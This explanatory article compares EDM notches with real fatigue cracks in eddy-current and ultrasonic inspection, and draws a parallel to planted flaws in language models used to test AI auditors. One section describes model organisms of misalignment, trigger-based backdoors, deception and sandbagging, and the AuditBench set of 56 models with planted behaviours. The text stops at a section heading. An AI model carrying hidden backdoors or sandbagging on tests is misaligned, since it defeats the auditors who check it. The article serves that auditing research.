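# Machined notches versus real fatigue cracks, and planted versus natural flaws in neural networks

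## Why are flaw detectors tested on flaws made on purpose?

Nondestructive evaluation is the branch of engineering concerned with finding faults in a part without damaging it. Inspectors use it on aircraft skins, engine discs and spacecraft tanks, mostly to look for cracks. In recent years AI researchers have begun to look for hidden behaviours in neural networks, such as a chatbot quietly favouring one country's interests in its answers, aiming to find them before the network goes into use.

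Engineers who inspect metal and AI researchers both need to know how well their methods detect flaws, and both mostly find out by making flaws themselves. The engineers cut thin slots into metal, and the researchers train a fault into a model that did not have it. These planted flaws stand in for natural flaws, which arise without anyone intending them, such as a crack that grows in service. Engineers have worried for decades about how well planted flaws represent natural ones, but AI researchers have worried about this for only a few years.

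### A detection rate needs an answer key

A detection rate is the number of flaws found divided by the number present, and in everyday inspection nobody knows how many are present. Suppose an inspector checks a thousand rivet holes and reports twelve cracks. Some of the twelve may be false alarms, and the logbook does not record the cracks the inspector missed, because a missed crack and a sound hole produce the same entry. Checking another thousand holes would not solve this. To measure the rate, testers give the inspector objects whose condition they already know but do not reveal.

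Engineers use such a trial to estimate the probability of detection (POD), the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size. The POD rises from close to zero for very small cracks to close to one for large ones. Engineers often quote a single point on this curve, the a90, which is the flaw size that the inspection finds 90% of the time.

The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), the usual handbook for these trials, states that their aim is to determine the largest crack the system can miss, not the smallest it can find. *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) explains that this size matters because NASA's analysts assume a crack of about that size already sits in the worst place on the part, and calculate the part's life from there. If the trial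 was too easy, the assumed crack is too small and the calculated life is too long.

The trial also needs unflawed sites, because an inspector who called every site cracked would never miss a crack. The Department of Defense therefore recommends at least three times as many unflawed sites as flawed ones.

### Why not use real cracks?

A fatigue crack grows gradually under repeated loading, such as the expansion and contraction of a fuselage on every flight. Its faces are usually rough and partly touch each other. Old aircraft contain many such cracks. The Department of Defense agrees that tests would ideally use hardware with flaws from actual service, provided that a representative selection exists and the flaws can be measured, but both conditions are hard to meet.

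The same handbook calls for at least 40 flaws if the instrument gives a graded signal and at least 60 if it gives only a yes or no, with sizes that cover the range where the curve rises. Collecting that many cracked parts from service is expensive, as *Generation of POD curves in the absence of service-induced cracked components* (2019) notes for aero engines. Inspecting a few cracks repeatedly does not make up for having too few. The handbook gives the example of a barrel of red and green apples, where having five inspectors agree that one apple is red provides information about the inspectors but no more about the barrel than a single inspection would.

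Real cracks are also hard to measure, because only their length shows on the surface. The traditional way to measure their depth is to break the specimen open. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1973 study by Bishop that is behind some of the detectable flaw sizes NASA still uses. Five to seven inspectors per method examined 420 fatigue cracks in aluminium panels, which were then destroyed to measure the cracks' true lengths and depths. Bishop's report gave only hits and misses for the eddy-current inspections, and later analysts who wanted the signal strengths could not repeat the inspections because the panels had been destroyed.

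Engineers make flaws for most trials because they cannot count on a supply of natural cracks. Natural cracks are occasionally available, as in *NDT Comparison of In-service Cracks, Manufactured Cracks and EDM Notches* (Piotrowski and Bode, 2006), which included some from a teardown programme on a retired Boeing 727.

One option is to grow a fatigue crack in the laboratory. A technician cuts a small starter notch, loads the specimen thousands of times until a crack grows from the notch, and then machines the notch away. This produces a real fatigue crack, though still a planted one, and how it is grown can affect how easy it is to find. In Bishop's set, cracks grown by bending tended to be more open than those grown by pulling. The fabricators also etched the panels with chemicals, after which many cracks were visible to the naked eye. The Department of Defense warns that a trial with cracks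 unlike those in the field may be "unnecessarily difficult or uselessly easy".

The cheaper option is to cut an EDM notch instead of making a crack. In EDM, or electrical discharge machining, sparks jump from a shaped electrode or wire to the metal and erode a narrow slot. The machinist chooses the notch's length and depth, so its size is known before the inspection starts. However, a notch does not resemble a crack very closely, because it is much wider. *Generation of POD curves* gives the minimum width of a notch as roughly 0.3 millimetres, while laboratory cracks can be as narrow as one micrometre. Some workshops cut notches under a tenth of a millimetre wide, but these are still far wider than the narrowest cracks.

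A notch's likeness to a real crack matters more for some instruments than for others. In eddy-current inspection, a coil carrying alternating current induces circulating currents in the metal beneath it. A crack diverts these currents, and the coil detects the disturbance. This method works on flaws at or near the surface. In ultrasonic inspection, a probe sends a pulse of high-frequency sound into the part and detects the echoes. A crack reflects some of the sound, and the echo's delay gives the distance to the crack. This method can detect flaws deep inside the metal.

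### Two jobs for a notch

Engineers use notches for two easily confused purposes, one of which is calibration. An eddy-current instrument puts out a voltage, which means little until the operator knows what voltage a flaw of known size produces. Kane and Koshti (2008), in *Comparison of Signal Response Between EDM Notch and Cracks in Eddy-Current Testing*, describe how the operator sets the instrument on a notch, scans the part, and treats any response above half the notch's amplitude as a defect. Notches suit this job because they are regular, so a notch should give the same reading next year or in another hangar.

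The other purpose of deliberately made flaws is to take the place of cracks in detection trials. Parker and colleagues recommend natural or load-grown flaws over notches for NASA's trials because they expect notches to differ less from one another than cracks do. For eddy-current work, the Department of Defense says notches may be enough to check that the scan covers the whole part, but are "insufficient to assess system response to actual fatigue flaws". According to *Design of NDI Capability Demonstrations*, in the Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design, notches are poor substitutes for surface fatigue cracks in eddy-current inspection, but may be the only possible choice for ultrasonic inspection below the surface.

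The two jobs are connected, because when an operator sets the alarm at half the notch's signal, any crack whose signal falls below that level goes unreported. Kane and Koshti planned their comparison partly to find out whether this half-amplitude rule was acceptable.

### Planted behaviour in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what text is likely to follow. It turns the input into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers, each of which combines them with other numbers that training has fixed. A model often has billions of these fixed numbers. The intermediate results are called activations. Developers often finetune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller body of text to change how it responds. Narrow finetuning uses text that concentrates on one topic or behaviour.

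Ordinary training can produce behaviour that nobody asked for. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) mentions deception and sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability on a test. The people who look for these natural flaws, usually called auditors, have two kinds of methods. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. An auditor chats with the model, or writes the first words of its answer and lets it continue. White-box methods work on the model's internals. An auditor reads the activations, or adds something to them during computation and watches how the output changes.

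AI researchers have even more reason than engineers to plant flaws. Engineers can break open a metal specimen and measure a crack's depth in millimetres to check a detector's reading. AI researchers can inspect every number in a network, but nobody can yet work out from those numbers everything the model will do, so even full access doesn't give them a complete list of flaws to check a detector against.

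A model organism is a neural network that researchers have deliberately trained to show a chosen fault, named after the flies and mice that biologists use in experiments. One common kind contains a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A group at the AI company Anthropic made the case for this approach in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 research agenda. A model that was very good at deception would also evade tests for deception, so the group proposed starting with models known to be deceptive because their makers had built them that way.

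The agenda also includes a scale of realism. At the low end, a model shows the bad behaviour because someone trained or instructed it to, which proves only that the behaviour is possible. Further up, the behaviour appears under ordinary training, and at the top it appears even though the developers designed the training to prevent it. The plan was to start at the low end and gradually reduce how much researchers push the model towards the behaviour. The models used to test auditors still tend to be low on this scale because, according to Szablewski and colleagues, researchers typically make them by narrow finetuning.

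*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest thing AI has to a tray of notched specimens. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. An automated investigator, itself a language model with a set of auditing tools, questions each model and then submits ten guesses about what is wrong with it. Another language model checks the guesses against the planted behaviour, which would be impossible if nobody knew the model's faults. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on every model with every set of tools. The repeated runs make the estimate for each model more precise, but they don't increase the number of different behaviours beyond 14.

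The closest, though imperfect, equivalent of crack size in a language model is the behaviour rate, the share of relevant prompts on which the model shows its planted behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues matched this rate before comparing models, reasoning that a model that shows the behaviour more often is easier to catch, whatever the behaviour's origin. Engineers who compare a notch with a crack have to match their sizes for much the same reason.

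### Two ways for a score to mislead

Both fields need to know when a detector's score on planted flaws also holds for natural ones. It may not hold if natural flaws give a different signal on average, or if their signals vary more around that average. Piotrowski and Bode saw both problems in their aircraft joints. The average signal differed considerably between notches, manufactured cracks and natural cracks, and only the natural cracks' signals varied widely.

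An invented example shows why a weaker signal should be distinguished from a more variable one. Suppose notches of a certain size give normally distributed signals with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the alarm is set at 50. The inspection will almost never miss a notch. If every real crack gives 60% of the signal of a matching notch, cracks of that size average 60 with a standard deviation of 6, and the inspection misses about 5% of them. If the cracks instead average 100 with a standard deviation of 40, it misses about 11%, and comparing the averages would not reveal the problem. In the first case, an engineer who knows the 60% figure can multiply the notch signals by 0.6 and get the right miss rate, because the average and the spread shrink together. In the second case, no multiplier can make the notch signals match the crack signals, because the notches don't have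 the extra variation that causes the misses.

Both worries have counterparts in AI. On signal strength, Szablewski and colleagues argue that scores on model organisms will carry over only if training has not made the behaviour unrealistically easy to read. Sheshadri and colleagues knew that a training method can make a model systematically easier or harder to audit, so they made each of their 14 behaviours in four ways. This gives more variety than a single method would, but it may not match the variety among flaws that arise by accident.

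## Why does a fatigue crack give a different signal from a machined notch?

A notch and a crack of the same length and depth differ in several ways, some of which affect one instrument more than another. Thompson, Forsyth and Lindgren (2007) separate these differences in *Discussion of Open Issues on Cracks Versus Notches*, a set of slides for a working group. They start with an ideal crack that has no width and smooth faces that no current or sound can cross. Comparing a notch with this ideal crack isolates the effect of width. They then add the shape and roughness of a real crack, which follows grain boundaries and grows through uneven stresses. Last, they add contact between the faces, which touch at high spots or through oxide and debris.

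The effect of width depends on dimensions an engineer can choose or measure, so a computer can calculate it for a whole class of cracks at once. Roughness and contact differ even between cracks of the same length and depth, so they make the signal vary from crack to crack as well as shifting the average.

### How a gap disturbs eddy currents

Eddy currents are strongest at the metal's surface. Ross (1992), in *Experimental and numerical study of reference standards for fatigue cracks*, gives the simplest formula for how they fade with depth:

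J = J₀ exp(−x√(πfμσ))

J is the current density at depth x, J₀ is its value at the surface, f is the frequency and σ is the metal's electrical conductivity. The metal's magnetic permeability, μ, measures how strongly it concentrates a magnetic field. At a depth of 1/√(πfμσ), called the skin depth, the current density has dropped to 37% of its surface value. Raising the frequency makes the skin depth smaller.

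A gap diverts currents around its ends and underneath it. This detour changes the currents' magnetic field, which changes the coil's impedance, or opposition to alternating current. Impedance combines resistance, which reflects the energy lost as heat, and reactance, which reflects the energy that the magnetic field stores and returns in each cycle. The instrument plots resistance horizontally and reactance vertically as a point on a screen, and a flaw moves the point.

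An ideal crack only forces the current to detour around it. An open notch does this too, but it also has air between its faces, and the magnetic field in that air stores energy, which raises the reactance. The resistance falls because the removed metal can no longer carry current and heat up.

The extra signal from an open gap grows with frequency. *Eddy current probe response to open and closed surface flaws* attributes this to Faraday induction, in which a changing magnetic field produces a voltage proportional to its rate of change. Currents run down one face of the notch and up the other, around the field in the gap, so a field that alternates faster produces a larger voltage for the same gap. The paper's experiments confirmed the theory on realistic flaws, where a load on the specimen changed how far the crack's mouth opened.

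### The effect of width in an Inconel plate

Thompson and colleagues calculated how a notch's width affects the signal for a plate of Inconel 600, a nickel alloy, 1.27 millimetres thick. The notch was 1 millimetre long and 0.5 millimetres deep, with widths of 0, 0.05 and 0.1 millimetres. The coil was 2.62 millimetres across, sat 0.73 millimetres above the plate and ran at 100 kilohertz. With the conductivity they used, the skin depth is about 1.6 millimetres, more than the plate's thickness, so the currents reached the far side. Thompson and colleagues also calculated the signal for a notch on that side.

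Opening the notch from zero to 0.1 millimetres raised the signal's amplitude by about 20%. Most of the increase was in the direction the point also moves when the coil rises slightly from the surface, an effect engineers call lift-off. Lift-off is a constant nuisance in hand inspection because any wobble of the probe causes it. Widening the notch and lifting the coil change the signal in similar ways because both put air in place of metal near the coil, so more energy goes into the field and less into heating the metal.

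Operators deal with lift-off by rotating the display until lift-off moves the point sideways, then reading only the vertical movement. *TM 1-1500-335-23*, a US military inspection manual, also suggests changing the ratio of vertical to horizontal sensitivity to make wobble less visible on the screen. In the Inconel calculation, the vertical part of the signal hardly changed as the notch got wider.

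The amplitude can grow while the vertical part stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ideal crack moves the point 60 units sideways and 80 units up. By Pythagoras's theorem, the amplitude is 100. If widening the crack into a notch adds 30 units sideways and nothing vertically, the amplitude becomes √(90² + 80²), or about 120. An inspector would then find the notch signal about 20% stronger than the crack signal when measuring amplitude, but equal to it when measuring only the vertical part.

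Whether width matters therefore depends on the probe and on what the operator counts as the signal. An absolute probe has a single coil and measures the metal under it. If the operator rotates the display so that lift-off is horizontal and reads only the vertical part of the signal, Thompson and colleagues expect a notch and an ideal crack to differ little in many cases, and the crack can give the larger signal. A differential probe has two coils balanced against each other, so it responds when the metal under one differs from the metal under the other. If the operator reads the full amplitude from this probe, the notch gives a significantly larger signal.

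The 20% figure is not a reliable guide to the typical case. The widest notch in the calculation was 0.1 mm, while many workshop notches are about 0.3 mm wide. Inspectors looking for small surface cracks also often use frequencies well above 100 kHz, where an open gap adds more to the signal. The calculation also leaves out roughness and contact, because it compares a notch only with the ideal crack.

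### When the faces touch

Where bare metal touches bare metal across a crack, current can cross instead of detouring along the crack faces. Thompson and colleagues state that these bridges will always affect the signal if they short-circuit currents that would otherwise follow the faces. A crack with many bridges disturbs the currents less than its length and depth would suggest. Reading the vertical part of the signal does not correct for this, because the bridges reduce the detour itself, which is the part of the signal that a notch and an ideal crack share.

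How much current crosses a crack depends on what lies between its faces. Oxide usually conducts poorly, so two faces can press firmly together and still be largely insulated from each other. Thompson and colleagues list among the influences whether the contacts conduct, whether the faces have rubbed together, and whether shot peening (bombarding a surface with small beads to harden it) has smeared metal over the surface. These differences don't arise in a notch, because its faces are too far apart to touch.

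According to Thompson and colleagues, the shape of a crack matters less for eddy currents than for ultrasound, but Ross found a case where it matters a good deal. Ross wanted artificial cracks to train a neural network to classify flaws in the thin stainless steel tubes of a heat exchanger in the Space Shuttle's main engine, because nobody had yet found a real flaw in the exchanger. Ross grew fatigue cracks in similar tubes, cut EDM notches in others, and compared their signals using a differential probe inside the tube. The notches gave signals similar to those of some cracks, but the crack signals were very sensitive to the crack's path and to the tiny secondary cracks around it.

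The direction of the probe's currents probably explains part of the difference. The currents run around the tube, so a flaw that also runs around it lies parallel to them and barely interrupts them, while a flaw along the tube cuts across them. If a crack turns from one direction towards the other, its signal changes even though its size does not.

Earlier researchers reached different conclusions about how well notches imitate cracks. Ross cites Hagemaier, who implied that the two give very similar signals on flat blocks, and Rummel and Moulder, who found that notches give larger signals because of their volume. The two views may be compatible, since the Inconel calculation supports either one, depending on which part of the signal one looks at.

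### Echoes from the faces of a crack

A flaw's width hardly affects the signal in ultrasonic inspection. Sound travelling through steel reflects almost completely when it reaches air, and even a very thin layer of air is enough. Ibrahim (1981), in *The Influence of Stress on the Detectability of Fatigue Cracks Using Ultrasonics*, puts the difference between a crack that is open to sound and one that is closed to it at only micrometres. Thompson and colleagues therefore consider the mirror-like reflection from an ideal crack equivalent to that from a notch.

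To find cracks that start at the far surface of a plate, inspectors often send the beam in at an angle. The far surface and the crack meet at a right angle, so the beam bounces off both and returns towards the probe. The beam usually consists of shear waves, in which the metal moves sideways to the direction of travel. Part of a shear wave can turn into a compression wave, in which the metal moves back and forth along the direction of travel. This part leaves at a different angle and misses the probe. The loss is worst for a common type of probe that sends its beam in at 60° to the vertical and so strikes an upright crack at 30° to its normal. The same loss occurs with slots, so it does not by itself distinguish them from cracks.

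Real cracks nevertheless return weaker echoes than slots. Ibrahim grew fatigue cracks 2, 4 and 6 millimetres deep in mild steel bars and found that slots of the same depths gave stronger echoes. Ibrahim also cites Birchak and Gardner, who found that an operator working from artificial flaws needs 10 to 30 decibels of extra amplification to detect and size fatigue cracks reliably. Every 20 decibels is a factor of ten in amplitude, so the extra amplification is roughly three to thirty times, which is too wide a range for a single correction.

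### Crack closure

A large part of the signal loss comes from crack closure, in which the crack's faces press together. Closure can begin while the crack is growing. The metal at the tip stretches permanently, and the crack then advances through it. The stretched metal takes up extra room between the faces, so they meet before the load is fully removed. Compression from outside the crack, such as stress left over from welding, closes it further.

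Where the faces of a crack meet, sound passes through and less of it returns to the probe. The faces touch only at their high spots, so the contact is never complete, but Ibrahim mentions reports of cracks becoming entirely transparent to ultrasound at a compression of only 20 megapascals. Closure also affects through-transmission, where one probe sends sound through the part to another and a crack shows up as a loss of sound. A closed crack lets more sound through than a notch does, so the loss is smaller.

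Ibrahim measured the effect by strapping a probe to each cracked bar and bending the bar to compress the crack. For a 6-millimetre crack in mild steel, the echo fell from 45 decibels to about 30 as the compression rose to 279 megapascals, around 60% of the stress at which the steel would deform permanently. The echo's amplitude dropped to less than a fifth, although the crack's depth had not changed. Cracks in an aluminium alloy closed more easily. With a 60° probe, the echo of a 2-millimetre crack disappeared at 45 megapascals and that of a 4-millimetre crack at 125, both well below the alloy's limit of 200.

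Crack closure can mislead inspectors because the stress during an inspection may differ from the stress that grew the crack. Ibrahim gives the example of plant that fatigues while hot or under pressure and may then go into compression when the operators shut it down. Aircraft have a similar problem at cold-worked holes, where the manufacturer has stretched the metal around a hole to leave it in compression, which slows crack growth. *Ultrasonic detectability of potentially closed cracks from cold-worked holes under loaded conditions* notes that engineers validating ultrasonic methods often assume a fatigue crack will reflect as much sound as an EDM notch or a saw cut. But the compression around a cold-worked hole can close a crack, which may then reflect very little.

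### A rough crack can be harder or easier to find

Rough faces weaken a mirror-like echo because sound from the high spots returns slightly before sound from the hollows, and the two sets of waves partly cancel. The rest of the sound scatters in many directions. Ibrahim cites a rule that scattering increases rapidly once the root-mean-square height of the roughness exceeds an eighth of the wavelength. Shear waves at 5 megahertz have a wavelength of roughly 0.65 millimetres in steel, so the threshold is about 0.08 millimetres. At 2 megahertz it is about 0.2 millimetres, so a face that is rough for a 5 megahertz probe may be fairly smooth for a 2 megahertz one.

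In their slides, Thompson and colleagues summarise a study that tested roughness and closure together in mild steel, but they don't name its author. The author grew fatigue cracks in plain steel and in weld metal, holding the stress intensity (a measure of how severely the load strains the crack tip) constant for each, and then examined them with ultrasound under compression of up to 150 megapascals. The study is probably A. B. Wooldridge's April 1980 report for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board. Ibrahim lists that report under a title that covers the same subjects, namely growth conditions, compressive stress, detection and sizing.

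How a crack grew significantly affected its echo, with and without compression. The range over which the stress intensity cycled during growth correlated well with the roughness of the crack's faces, and the author believed that this roughness caused the changes in the echo. Rougher cracks gave weaker mirror-like reflections. Compression also weakened the reflections, but it affected the roughest cracks least, presumably because their high spots held the faces apart.

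Ibrahim's experiments on welds agree about compression but not about how strong the echo is without it. Ibrahim grew cracks under the same loading in an untreated weld and in one heated at 950°C for an hour. The cracks in the heat-treated weld had coarser facets and gave much stronger echoes. With a 45° probe at 2 megahertz, the echo from a 2-millimetre crack was 64.5 decibels in the heat-treated weld and 42 in the untreated one, a difference of about thirteen times in amplitude. Ibrahim found that the rate at which sound fades differed between the welds by only 0.08 decibels per millimetre, and judged this too small to explain the stronger echoes.

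Ibrahim's explanation is that many of the coarse facets happened to face the 45° beam and reflected it straight back. If so, roughness can weaken or strengthen an echo, depending on the angle of the facets and the position of the probe. This would also fit a smaller result, that nearly all of the mild steel cracks gave different echoes from their two sides (43 and 47 decibels for the 6-millimetre crack). There would be no reason to expect this difference from a slot with two flat, parallel faces.

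Ibrahim used the same machine settings for both welds, but cracks of equal depth still differed as much as some notches differ from cracks. How a technician grows a laboratory crack is therefore only one of the things that affect how easy it is to find.

### The tip of the crack and what is inside it

When sound passes the edge of a crack, a little of it diffracts, spreading out in all directions. Inspectors can use the arrival time of this faint tip echo to work out the crack's depth, which they can't reliably judge from the strength of the main echo. A notch is a poor model of the tip echo because its bottom is a narrow surface that can reflect sound, while a crack narrows to a sharp edge. Thompson and colleagues expect even an ideal crack to give a different tip signal from a notch, often a weaker one, which roughness and contact between the crack's faces can weaken further.

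In the mild-steel study, when a compression-wave probe sent its beam almost parallel to the crack, tip echoes were typically 50 decibels below the echo from the specimen's back wall at the same distance, or about one three-hundredth of its amplitude. In clean metal, the tip echoes could still be used to measure depth with an error of about 1 millimetre by averaging several probes, though single readings could be wrong by several millimetres. A small amount of compression made the tip echoes undetectable. Inclusions, which are specks of foreign material in the steel, also made them practically impossible to identify, because a speck can produce its own echo. *Detection of Closed Internal Fatigue Cracks*, a review that concentrates on shear waves at crack tips, likewise treats partly closed cracks separately from open ones.

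An inspector who uses tip echoes may therefore size notches accurately but closed cracks poorly, even if both give a clear main echo. Closure near the tip also makes a crack look shorter than it is, because the beam reflects only from the part that is open enough.

Cracks in service can fill with water, oil, paint or sealant. Liquid can weaken the echo by letting sound through the crack, but the mild-steel study found that the effect depends on the angle. For shear waves arriving at 20° to the crack's normal, liquid slightly increased the reflection. At 45° it reduced it modestly, and at 30° the author considered large reductions likely. A 60° probe produces the 30° case on an upright crack, so liquid can weaken the echo most with a probe that already gives weak echoes. Testers could fill a notch with liquid too, but its gap would be far wider than a crack's, and the author's theoretical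 model was of a thin gap with parallel sides.

### Changes in the metal around a crack

Fatigue changes the metal beside a crack, and a notch of exactly the same shape would not reproduce that change. Common stainless steels, such as types 304 and 316, are mostly austenite, a crystal structure that is not magnetic. Repeated straining can turn some of the austenite into martensite, which is magnetic. The strain is greatest at the crack's tip, so an advancing crack can leave magnetic metal along both its faces.

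Eddy currents respond to this because the permeability μ affects both the coil's magnetic field and how deep the currents reach. The instrument's signal therefore combines the effects of the gap and the magnetic metal. *T.O. 33B-1-1*, another US military manual, advises against calibrating on drilled holes in magnetic steel, with few exceptions, because the currents penetrate so little that the responses are inconsistent.

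Uchimoto, of Tohoku University, says inspectors of stainless steel have to consider influences including martensite, crack closure and oxide between the crack faces. Experiments and calculations on fatigue cracks in type 316 steel showed that heating the cracks shifted the signal's phase (its direction on the impedance screen) and lowered its amplitude. Calibrating on a notch with the same length and depth as the crack would not have prepared an inspector for either change.

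Spark machining also alters the metal, but differently from fatigue. It leaves a heat-affected layer, which Thompson and colleagues list among the things that affect a notch's signal, along with the wear and shape of the electrode. Computer models can miss these changes to the metal. Ross's equations give the stainless tubing the permeability of free space, which suits undamaged austenite but leaves out any martensite that the fatigue cracks had formed.

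## How large is the difference when it is measured?

As a rule of thumb, inspectors sometimes assume that the eddy-current signal from a fatigue crack can be 60% as strong as that from a rectangular EDM notch of similar size. Nakagawa, Yang and colleagues (2009), in *Study of the Effects of EDM Notch Width on Eddy Current Signal*, investigated how much of this difference the notch's width could explain.

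### Narrower and narrower notches

They cut twelve notches in a titanium alloy and twelve in a nickel alloy. Each set had one notch for every combination of two sizes (0.51 mm long by 0.25 mm deep, and 0.76 mm long by 0.38 mm deep), two profiles (rectangular and semicircular) and three widths (0.127, 0.076 and 0.025 mm). They scanned every notch with absolute and differential probes at several frequencies. Because a notch with no width can't be cut, they estimated its signal with a computer model.

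Larson, Lo and Nakagawa (2010), in *Investigation of the effects of notch width on eddy current response*, report that at 2 megahertz, in alloys that conduct poorly, a semi-elliptical notch of zero width gave a signal 25 to 42% smaller than a rectangular notch of the same length and depth that was 0.127 millimetres wide. That leaves 58 to 75% of the signal, so the rule of thumb falls near the bottom of the range.

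This comparison changes the notch's shape as well as its width. The imaginary notch was a semi-ellipse, which has π/4, or about 79%, of the area of the rectangle around it. If the signal were proportional to area, the change of shape alone would reduce it to 79%, and removing the width would then reduce it by only another 5 to 26%. The signal is only approximately proportional to area, but some of the measured reduction probably comes from shape. The combined figure is still useful to inspectors who calibrate on rectangular notches, because many surface cracks are closer to a semi-ellipse.

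In aluminium, Larson and colleagues found a difference of about 50% between the widest notches and the zero-width estimate. Aluminium conducts much better than titanium or nickel alloys, so its skin depth is smaller. In *Slots vs. cracks in eddy current NDE*, Beissner (1994) calculated that, in nonmagnetic metal, the ratio of an open slot's signal to a closed slot's rises almost linearly with the slot's width in skin depths and depends little on its length and proportions. At 2 megahertz, the skin depth is about 0.07 millimetres in the aluminium alloy and 0.46 millimetres in a typical titanium alloy. A notch 0.127 millimetres wide is therefore nearly two skin depths wide in aluminium but only about a quarter of one in titanium. Beissner's main formula assumes that the skin depth is small compared with the flaw, which is not true of the titanium notches, so it explains the direction of the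 difference better than its size.

The aluminium figure probably overstates the problem in ordinary inspections, since Larson and colleagues note that 2 megahertz is unusually high for aluminium. At 200 kilohertz the skin depth would be about 0.21 millimetres, and the same notch would be only 0.6 skin depths wide. Beissner found that closing the slot had no significant effect in strongly magnetic metals.

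### Laboratory cracks in three alloys

A zero-width notch is an idealized crack. Larson and Nakagawa (2009), in *Studies on EC Inspection and Modeling toward MAPOD Applications*, compared it with real fatigue cracks in aluminium, titanium and Inconel 718, a nickel alloy. (MAPOD, or model-assisted POD, replaces part of a detection trial with calculation.) Technicians had grown the cracks for a different study by bending bars with starter notches, cycling the load between 8% and 80% of what would permanently deform the metal. They then milled and ground away the starter notches so that the probe would measure only the cracks.

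Larson and Nakagawa scanned the bars at 2 megahertz with a differential probe. The aluminium cracks gave signals about 50% lower than notches 0.127 millimetres wide and about 35% lower than notches 0.076 millimetres wide. A figure such as 60% of a notch's signal therefore doesn't mean much without the notch's width, and many workshop notches are wider than either of these.

Most of the aluminium cracks gave signals close to the estimate for a notch of zero width. Larson and Nakagawa made this estimate by extending the measured trend in a straight line, because the computer model had underestimated the effect of width in aluminium. If the estimate is right, the notch's width accounts for most of the difference between notches and cracks in aluminium, and contact between the crack's faces adds little. Pulling or compressing the bars hardly changed the signals, possibly because an insulating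 layer of oxide covered the faces.

Every crack in titanium gave a weaker signal than the zero-width estimate. When Larson and Nakagawa pulled the bars, which opens the cracks, the signals moved closer to the estimate. Some of the Inconel cracks already agreed fairly well with it, and a small pull brought the main exception into agreement too. This suggests that contact between the crack faces had weakened the signals. After the pull ended, the signals in both alloys stayed near their higher level. A crack's signal can therefore depend on past loads, even if the crack's size has not changed.

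### A ratio that changes with depth

Smith, of the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, measured notches and fatigue cracks in flat plates. Thompson (2005), in *Review of Current Status/Action Items*, reproduces the curves Smith fitted to the results, in which x is the flaw's depth in inches and y is the signal in divisions of the instrument's screen:

Notches: y = 36,999x² + 225.21x − 0.4251

Cracks: y = 46,438x² − 172.63x + 0.0262

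The lower curve must belong to the cracks, because Smith used the curves to calculate a knockdown factor, the ratio by which engineers reduce a notch signal to estimate the signal from a crack of the same size.

At a depth of 0.010 inches (0.25 millimetres), the curves give 5.5 divisions for a notch and 2.9 for a crack, or 53% of the notch signal. At 0.015 inches (0.38 millimetres), they give 11.3 and 7.9, or 70%. The 60% rule lies between these percentages, but no single factor fits both depths. A factor measured on the deeper cracks would make the shallower ones seem easier to detect than they are.

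Both sets of flaws followed their curves closely, with depth accounting for 99% of the variation in the notch signals and 98% in the crack signals. An engineer with only these plates might conclude that a crack's signal is nearly as predictable as a notch's.

### Cracks from a retired Boeing 727

The cracks in the Boeing 727 study had grown during service in a Delta Air Lines 727-200 that had reached its design service goal, the length of service its designers had planned for. In a teardown programme funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, engineers examined the fuselage's lap joints, where rivets hold overlapping sheets of aluminium together. Cracks can grow from many neighbouring rivet holes at once in these joints, so airlines need to know how small a crack their inspectors can find.

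Piotrowski and Bode, who worked at Delta and Sandia National Laboratories, used four kinds of specimen. The first were naturally cracked joints from the aircraft. The second were lower skins that had cracked in service, which engineers reassembled with new top skins and fasteners. The third had manufactured cracks, which technicians grew from starter notches by repeated pulling before removing the notches. The fourth were the notched plates that inspectors use to calibrate their instruments.

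Piotrowski and Bode tested four eddy-current techniques. One used a small pencil-shaped probe at medium frequency from inside the fuselage. The other three worked from outside. Two of these used low frequencies, which penetrate further into the stack of sheets. One had a probe that slides along the row of rivets, and the other had a probe that rotates around each rivet. The fourth was a remote-field technique, in which the receiving coil mainly detects the magnetic field that has passed through the metal. For each technique, they reported the length of natural crack that gave the same signal as a notch 0.100 inches (2.5 millimetres) long.

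| Technique | Layers in the notched plate (mm) | Layers in the cracked joint (mm) | Matching crack length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-frequency pencil probe | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.110 in (2.8 mm) |
| Low-frequency sliding probe | 2.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.225 in (5.7 mm) |
| Low-frequency rotating probe | 1.0 / 0.5 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.240 in (6.1 mm) |
| Remote-field rotating probe | 1.0 / 0.5 / 1.0 | 1.8 / 1.0 (reassembled) | 0.080 in (2.0 mm) |

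With the pencil probe, notches and cracks were almost interchangeable. With the two low-frequency probes, a crack had to be more than twice as long as the notch to give the same signal. With the remote-field probe, a crack shorter than the notch gave the same signal.

These figures are lengths, so they can't be compared directly with the 60% rule. Converting them to signal strengths depends on how quickly the signal grows with length. If the signal is proportional to length, the sliding-probe result means a crack gives 44% of the signal of an equally long notch. If the signal grows with the square of the length, the figure is only 20%.

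The different layer thicknesses weaken the comparison, because a flaw under more metal generally gives a weaker signal. The rotating-probe result is the most convincing in this respect, since its notched plate had the same layers as the aircraft. It also has the longest matching crack. The sliding probe's notches lay under 2.0 millimetres of aluminium. If the aircraft's cracks were in the innermost sheet, they lay under only 1.5 millimetres, which should have made them easier to detect. The difference in thickness is therefore unlikely to explain why the cracks gave weaker signals.

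Notch width probably does not explain the two low-frequency results either, because width matters less at low frequencies. Crack direction may matter more. Piotrowski and Bode note that the sliding probe is sensitive to it, and natural cracks do not all run in the direction of a calibration notch.

The remote-field result is harder to interpret because both the technique and the specimens changed. The cracks in the reassembled joints formed in service, but the top skins and fasteners around them were new. The cracks also lay under more metal than the notches did, which should have weakened their signals. Piotrowski and Bode were still waiting for remote-field data from the aircraft's own joints, so the reversal may be partly due to the reassembly.

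### Why the natural cracks varied so much

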